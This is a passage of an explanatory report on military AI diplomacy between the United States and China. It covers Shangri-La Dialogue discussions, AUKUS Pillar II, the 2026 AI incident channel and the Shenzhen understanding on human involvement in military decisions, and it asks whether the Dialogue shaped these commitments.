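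Speakers also drew lessons from Ukraine. In 2024 Bauer cited Ukraine's successes to argue that partners should develop new technology together and make the battlefield easier to see. The Asia New Zealand Foundation's account of the 2025 summit listed "AI-driven command systems" among the tools now used in Ukraine alongside tanks and troops.

On 31 May 2024, US and Singaporean officials signed a memorandum on using commercial technologies such as AI and autonomy to solve military problems. They signed it in the summit hotel, at a bilateral meeting rather than a summit session, while Austin and Ng Eng Hen, then Singapore's defence minister, watched. The work includes defences against drones, according to Connected to India's *Singapore-United States defence MoU spans harnessing AI and other dual-use technologies* (2024). Haugh spoke about responsible AI at the special session the next day.

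AUKUS, the defence partnership of Australia, Britain and the United States, covers nuclear-powered submarines under Pillar I and the sharing of other advanced technology, including AI, under Pillar II. In 2024 delegates asked several ministers about Pillar II. Collins said New Zealand was considering taking part, Canada's minister said his country had much to contribute, and Marles said that including Japan would depend on how much progress the three founders had made.

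In April 2026 a British parliamentary committee called progress on Pillar II of AUKUS "disappointing and inadequate", as Dobell recounts. A month later, on the summit weekend, the three governments announced Pillar II's first project, which concerns undersea vehicles. They will develop payloads and other systems for each country's own drones rather than build a common drone, with delivery starting in 2027, according to the Australian Department of Defence's *AUKUS partners launch project* (2026). Mothership described the purpose as protecting undersea infrastructure, but the project's stated aims, which Dobell quotes, also include "strike capabilities". The ministers met at the US embassy in Singapore, according to the U.S. Department of War's *Joint Statement, AUKUS Defense Ministers' Meeting*, so the announcement was not made at the Dialogue itself.

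In 2023 the Pentagon announced Replicator, a plan to field thousands of cheap autonomous drones within two years, mainly to offset China's larger numbers of ships and missiles. Replicator does not appear in the IISS's summary of Austin's 2024 speech, which instead lists a missile interceptor to be developed with Japan, and jet engines and armoured vehicles to be made with India. The closest public reference came on the sidelines that year, when Admiral Paparo told the *Washington Post* columnist Josh Rogin that he wanted to turn the Taiwan Strait into an "unmanned hellscape" if China invaded.

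Japan's best-reported contribution was about cyber security rather than weapons. In 2025 its then defence minister, Gen Nakatani, warned of growing state-sponsored cyberattacks and repeated damage to undersea cables, according to International Intrigue's *The five spiciest quotes from this year's Shangri-La Dialogue*.

The projects were more concrete than the warnings. The AUKUS project has a delivery date, and the US–Singapore memorandum has two agencies to carry it out. But The Next Web noted that the 2026 summit produced no agreement on military AI.

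### Rules for ships, with or without crews

Speakers have discussed rules for encounters at sea in some detail, but mostly for crewed ships. Navies in the region already have the Code for Unplanned Encounters at Sea, a voluntary set of signals and manoeuvres. In 2024 Admiral Linda Fagan, then head of the US Coast Guard, said coastguards needed something similar.

Riho Aizawa, a Japanese defence researcher, returned to that gap in 2025 and asked a maritime panel how to stop an accident from escalating into a wider conflict. Radakin thought new mechanisms might be worth having and recalled the Cold War arrangements with Moscow. Such rules could set how close ships may come and how each side should manage its aircraft and sonar, but governments would first need clear communication and the political authority to negotiate them.

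Rear Admiral Hu Gangfeng, the head of China's delegation that year, agreed that front-line forces should follow the existing rules strictly, but he mainly argued that the danger starts when a country sends warships close to another's waters. In support he cited *The Book of Why*, by the computer scientist Judea Pearl, which is about cause and effect. Hu wanted fewer of these voyages, which Radakin's rules would only make safer.

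Neither admiral mentioned uncrewed vessels in that discussion, and nobody asked about them. Drones raise questions that the older rules did not have to cover, such as whom to call when one comes too close and whether seizing or sinking one counts as an attack. A year later, three of the governments represented in Singapore announced new equipment for undersea drones.

### What China asked for and what US speakers offered

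In 2024 Dong Jun called for better security governance of new technologies and an end to "technology blockades". He also said a "small yard with high fences" would find no support in the region. American officials use almost the same phrase for strict export controls on a few technologies, above all advanced chips. The IISS's summary of the speech does not mention chips, but his audience would have understood the target. Dong treated chips as a matter of development and fairness, and did not offer any limit on the PLA's use of them in return.

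Meng made more specific requests in 2026. He said that people must keep control of war and weapons "at all times" and warned against a "rules vacuum". He also said China would support a legally binding agreement "when conditions are ripe", but did not say what those conditions were. The Chinese state broadcaster CGTN (2026) presented reform of global security governance as one of the delegation's main themes.

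The American offer changed between the two summits. In 2024 Haugh offered voluntary principles and technical cooperation with partners, but he contrasted the US approach with that of countries that use AI to control their societies, so he was hardly inviting Beijing to take part. *Remarks by Secretary of War Pete Hegseth at the 2026 Shangri-La Dialogue* (Hegseth, 2026), the official text of his speech, does not mention AI, autonomy or drones, as Mothership's reporters had noticed. The text leaves out the questions afterwards, and Hegseth did discuss AI guardrails with a reporter that evening. In the speech, he offered China "open lines of military-to-military communication", which he called a "practical guardrail". He also said that rules without hard power behind them were not worth the paper they were written on.

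China was thus asking for legal rules at some unspecified date, while the United States was offering telephone calls that could begin without waiting for a treaty. The two proposals are compatible, but neither deals directly with the use of AI that Meng criticised. The Pentagon says its forces used AI in the Iran war to sift data and make faster targeting decisions, which is decision support. A person still formally made the decisions, so the practice could meet Meng's demand for human control even if the reviewer had only seconds for each target. To rule out such brief reviews, governments would have to agree on how much time and information the reviewer needs.

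Southeast Asian officials sought a middle ground between the two positions. Chan Chun Sing said in 2026 that "no government wants an uncontrollable AI-enabled weapons system" and argued that willing countries should build trust in smaller groups rather than wait for everyone, according to MINDEF. Raja Nushirwan Zainal Abidin of Malaysia's National Security Council compared AI to mobile phones, whose rival technical standards eventually converged. He thought AI standards would have to converge too, but did not expect it soon.

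## Where did the US and China make their AI commitments, and did the Dialogue help?

The American and Chinese presidents made their AI commitments at their own summits, not at the Shangri-La Dialogue. Diplomats did the preparatory work under Biden, while finance and trade officials have led the talks under Trump.

### Woodside, Geneva and Lima

At Woodside in November 2023, Biden and Xi agreed to start government talks on AI, the two countries' first formal channel on the subject, according to Fudan University's *Prospects for the AI agenda at the 2026 China-US summit in Beijing* (2026). Diplomats and technology officials held the first round in Geneva on 14 May 2024. They discussed AI risks and global governance but issued no joint statement. A second round was planned but did not take place after Trump returned to office.

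The Woodside and Geneva meetings both took place before Austin and Dong met in Singapore on 31 May 2024, so the Singapore talks cannot have produced either. Timing alone would not show that those talks influenced any later commitment.

In Lima on 16 November 2024, Biden and Xi agreed on "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". The wording is from the American readout, quoted in *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?* (Lonergan, 2026). The agreement covers only that decision, so both militaries remain free to use AI to detect a launch, judge an enemy's intentions and draft the options that a president sees. A leader could formally make the decision while relying on software for all the information behind it.

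The presidents reached their clearest agreement on military AI just as the defence ministers' channel was closing. Dong refused to meet Austin in Laos a few days later.

### From Beijing to Shenzhen

Trump and Xi named AI as a promising area for cooperation when they met in Busan, South Korea, in October 2025. Before their Beijing summit in May 2026, the *Wall Street Journal* reported that the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, would lead a new AI dialogue. According to researchers at Fudan University, officials were considering three risks: failures of advanced models, autonomous weapons behaving in uncontrolled ways, and attacks by terrorists or criminals using openly available models. The researchers say trade negotiators were a practical choice because their teams already met often.

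China announced an AI dialogue after the Beijing summit but gave no date. A week later, the United States had issued no similar statement, according to *What the Trump-Xi Summit Revealed, and Left Unsaid*, an assessment by CSIS, a Washington think tank. Trump told reporters that the two sides had discussed working together on AI safety standards.

The talks became more specific in New York on 20 September, when Bessent proposed to Vice Premier He Lifeng that each country alert the other to serious AI incidents. Bessent left chip export controls out of the proposal, and Beijing did not immediately say whether it accepted, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China*. Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026) reported that, according to China's commerce ministry, the two sides had held their first AI dialogue "under the China-US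 economic and trade consultation mechanism" during that month's trade talks. The earlier Geneva talks were part of a different process.

Xi made a state visit to Washington from 23 to 25 September, and the two governments then announced the dialogue and the incident channel. Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November.

| Meeting in 2026 | American account | Chinese account |
|---|---|---|
| Beijing, May | No announcement of a dialogue in the first week | An AI dialogue, with no date |
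| Washington, September | An "SI Dialogue", with the next exchange "by November 2026", and a channel for SI incidents | An "AI Dialogue", with the next exchange "in November 2026", and a channel for AI incidents |
| Shenzhen, November | Humans always involved in military decisions, and no autonomy for major military actions | Xi's call to keep AI under human control, with no mention of military decisions |

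The September texts are nearly identical, but they use different terms for AI. The American text uses "SI", short for "super intelligence", which has been the Trump administration's official term for AI since that month. In the administration's documents, the term does not mean AI beyond human ability. The White House said that the two leaders had agreed to use it, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026). But the Chinese text, which *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes beside the American one, uses "AI" throughout. The difference is harmless as long as both sides know that they mean the same technology.

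Neither text defines an incident. Chinese negotiators ran out of time for details and left them for November, according to *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, a post by Yuyuan Tantian (玉渊谭天), a commentary account linked to China's state broadcaster. The post lists what they still had to settle: what counts as a major risk, which incidents a government must report, how quickly and with what information, and what happens if it fails to report them. Bessent described a similar agenda on 10 November and added the testing of advanced models before release, according to *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026). He also wanted to discuss how to keep human judgement "firmly in command".

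It is unclear whether the November exchange took place. Officials may have counted their talks at the Shenzhen summit, since Bessent had said the summit would advance the dialogue and The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) referred to a "new Shenzhen dialogue". But five days after the summit, a photo caption in *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026), an opinion article in the Chinese business publication Caixin, still described the next round as due in November. The caption may have been out of date, though neither Bessent's reported comments after Shenzhen nor China's account of the meeting mentions a completed round.

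The evidence for the Shenzhen understanding on military AI is Bessent's account of it. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reproduces from Reuters three versions he gave in a television interview on 20 November. The first and broadest was that "humans should always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes". He then said that SI should not be "autonomous for major military actions", and later that no major operation should begin without human involvement.

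These versions would allow very different things. The last version would let drones choose every target in an offensive, as long as a human, such as a general, was involved in launching it. The broadest version would require a person to take part in each choice of target. Even then, "involved" is weaker than "in control", because an officer who approves a list of targets without reading it is involved.

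Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026) gives Beijing's account of the same meeting. Xi said the two countries should guard against AI's safety risks and ensure that it "always remains under human control". Xinhua presents this as Xi's proposal, not as an agreement between the two men. The accounts do not contradict each other, since military decisions could fall under Xi's general phrase. But in a dispute, an American official could not cite a Chinese text that accepts Bessent's version. As Udinmwen (2026) pointed out in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, neither side has explained how the understanding would work.

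### Why this is not arms control

The dialogue and the incident channel do not restrain either country's AI development or change the balance of power between them, and they have no means of enforcement or verification. Lonergan therefore classes them as confidence-building measures, like those Washington and Moscow used in the Cold War.

An incident channel is useful because AI failures can be ambiguous. Fudan University's researchers note that governments find it increasingly hard to tell a malfunction from an accidental escalation or a deliberate attack. If an uncrewed American boat misread the traffic and rammed a Chinese patrol vessel, a quick message explaining the software fault would give Beijing a reason to wait before responding. But Washington would send the same message if it had rammed the vessel on purpose. Beijing would be more likely to believe the message if earlier reports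 about smaller incidents had turned out to be true.

A government that makes those earlier reports admits to a malfunction, which reveals a weakness and perhaps a system that its rival did not know about. Both governments want to lead in AI, so each will be tempted to report little. The Yuyuan Tantian post suggests penalties for failing to report. These would address the problem, but they would also turn a voluntary measure into an obligation that somebody has to enforce.

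The Shenzhen understanding, which came two weeks after Lonergan's article, is harder to classify. A rule that humans must take part in military decisions limits how armies use a weapon, as some arms control agreements do. But for now the understanding is a statement of intent, with no agreed text and no way to check compliance. The satellites used to count missile silos cannot show whether an officer studied a target before approving it.

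The Foundation for Defense of Democracies, an American think tank that favours a hard line on China, considers such technology talks more process than substance, according to Fudan University's summary. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, thinks the talks help relations but also wants tighter export controls. Washington has taken roughly that approach. The Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced chips three days before the Shenzhen summit, and Bessent said afterwards that the competition would not affect the understanding on military use.

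Finance and trade officials lead the AI dialogue, while the two militaries have their own working group on crisis communications. An officer who needs to explain a drone's behaviour within minutes would have to know which channel to use and who will answer, and the September announcements do not settle this.

### Other venues for military AI

Since 2023, the United States has promoted its own voluntary principles in the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy, which General Haugh recommended in Singapore in 2024. China has not endorsed the declaration.

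Both countries have become less willing to sign the statements issued at REAIM, a series of international summits on responsible military AI. At The Hague in 2023, both endorsed a general call to action. In Seoul in 2024, the United States endorsed a more detailed "blueprint" and China did not. In A Coruña, Spain, in February 2026, neither joined the 35 countries that endorsed the declaration.

Governments exchanged views on military AI at the United Nations in June 2026. China generally favours making global AI rules at the UN. In a 2021 position paper, which Lonergan quotes, it warned that military AI could deepen "strategic miscalculation" and damage the strategic balance. The Trump administration is much more sceptical of giving the UN that role. Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, told the Security Council in September 2025 that the United States rejected centralised control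 of AI by international bodies.

ASEAN's defence ministers issued a joint statement on AI in the defence sector in February 2025, but it commits only their governments. China also hosts the Xiangshan Forum, where speakers in September 2026 gave much the same warnings about AI and decision time as speakers in Singapore.

Private experts can discuss cases that officials would rather avoid. The Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, and Tsinghua University have held unofficial (Track 2) talks on AI and security since 2019. Brookings also hosted a discussion in October 2026 on making the official dialogue practical, according to China Daily's *Experts chart practical ways for AI dialogue* (2026). Yuyuan Tantian interviewed people from both countries, including a central participant in Track 2 talks, and concluded that the prospects for cooperation looked better than they had a few months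 earlier. These experts can test ideas and pass them on to their governments, which still have to adopt them.

### Can any commitment be traced to Singapore?

The available accounts credit other meetings, not the Dialogue, with the AI commitments. Crediting the Dialogue would require a negotiator's statement that the idea came up there, or a document that refers to a meeting there. Bessent attributed the Shenzhen understanding to the two presidents. Fudan University's history of the AI talks covers Woodside, Geneva, Lima and Busan but doesn't mention Singapore. That omission is only weak evidence, because the history was meant to describe presidential diplomacy and might have left out a useful conversation between officers.

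In the clearest link between the leaders' talks and the Dialogue, the talks came first. When Hegseth discussed AI guardrails with a reporter in Singapore in May 2026, he was describing what the two countries had already agreed in Beijing to discuss.

At the 2026 panel on strategic stability, General Meng said that people must keep control of war and weapons "at all times". Xi used similar wording six months later, when he wanted AI "always" under human control. Meng was more probably repeating his government's position than giving Xi a new one, since Biden and Xi had already used the language of human control in Lima.

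The Dialogue may have helped indirectly. Austin and Dong used their 2024 meeting to support a working group on crisis communications, and officers who know each other are better placed to handle an incident, whether or not it involves AI. This benefits military relations in general. Showing that it also helped the AI talks would require evidence that the working group's members advised Bessent or He, or that the incident channel borrowed from the group's procedures.

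### Hegseth's attack and a reply

In 2026, Hegseth called for "less Shangri-La", questioning whether conferences like this one are worth the effort. Eugene Tan, a research fellow at RSIS, replied in a commentary, *Defence Diplomacy in a Time of Digital Threats* (2026), that a heavily armed state is not necessarily safe when cheap technologies can hit both civilian and military targets. He thinks conferences do not change the world by themselves, but they let governments explain their policies, exchange views and talk informally.

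Tan's defence of the Dialogue is limited. He finds its topics too broad for detailed work on digital threats and prefers specialised meetings, such as the Digital Defence Symposium. His school organises that symposium with a cyber security centre set up by ASEAN's defence ministers, so he has an interest in recommending it. His criticism is still sound, because a plenary speech cannot settle which AI failures a government should report.

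Hegseth first met Dong in person at another gathering of defence ministers, in Kuala Lumpur, which also supports part of Tan's argument. Hegseth's complaint makes more sense as an objection to holding conferences instead of spending on the military than as a rejection of talks with China.

### Do the undersea principles offer a model?

GUIDE, the set of undersea-infrastructure principles from the 2026 summit, is the best example of the Dialogue helping governments to produce something. The commentator Cheyenne Ong cites it to argue that defence conferences can outdo the UN. A small group can move faster than one in which every member has to agree, and can act before bad practices in using a technology become fixed. That risk is half of the "Regulation Paradox" Chan Chun Sing described at the summit. The other half is that rules made too early may stifle innovation.

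But the UN's record on digital security is better than the comparison suggests. Governments have negotiated at the UN since 1998, through six groups of experts and two larger working groups. As Tan notes, they agreed on norms of responsible behaviour and recognised that international law applies in cyberspace. This took many years, but the United States and China were both involved.

GUIDE would be hard to copy for military AI because cables and weapons give governments different incentives. Countries that share information about damaged cables and help each other with repairs benefit even if a hostile state stays out. A cut cable is also easy to detect, and ships leave tracks. But an army that slows its targeting so that people can review each strike may fear losing to a rival that doesn't, and it cannot easily see what the rival is doing.

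Some AI rules would make sense even if China didn't adopt them. Testing a system before using it, training its operators and keeping a way to switch it off all protect an army from its own mistakes. A group of willing countries could adopt such rules in Singapore, but the Political Declaration already includes much of this.

Rules that limit what the United States and China do to each other would need both countries' agreement. GUIDE also depended on work done before the summit, at ASEAN's defence ministers' meeting. Bessent and He, or their colleagues in the two defence ministries, would have to do the equivalent work on military AI first. They could then announce the result at the Dialogue, if Beijing sent someone with the authority to sign it.
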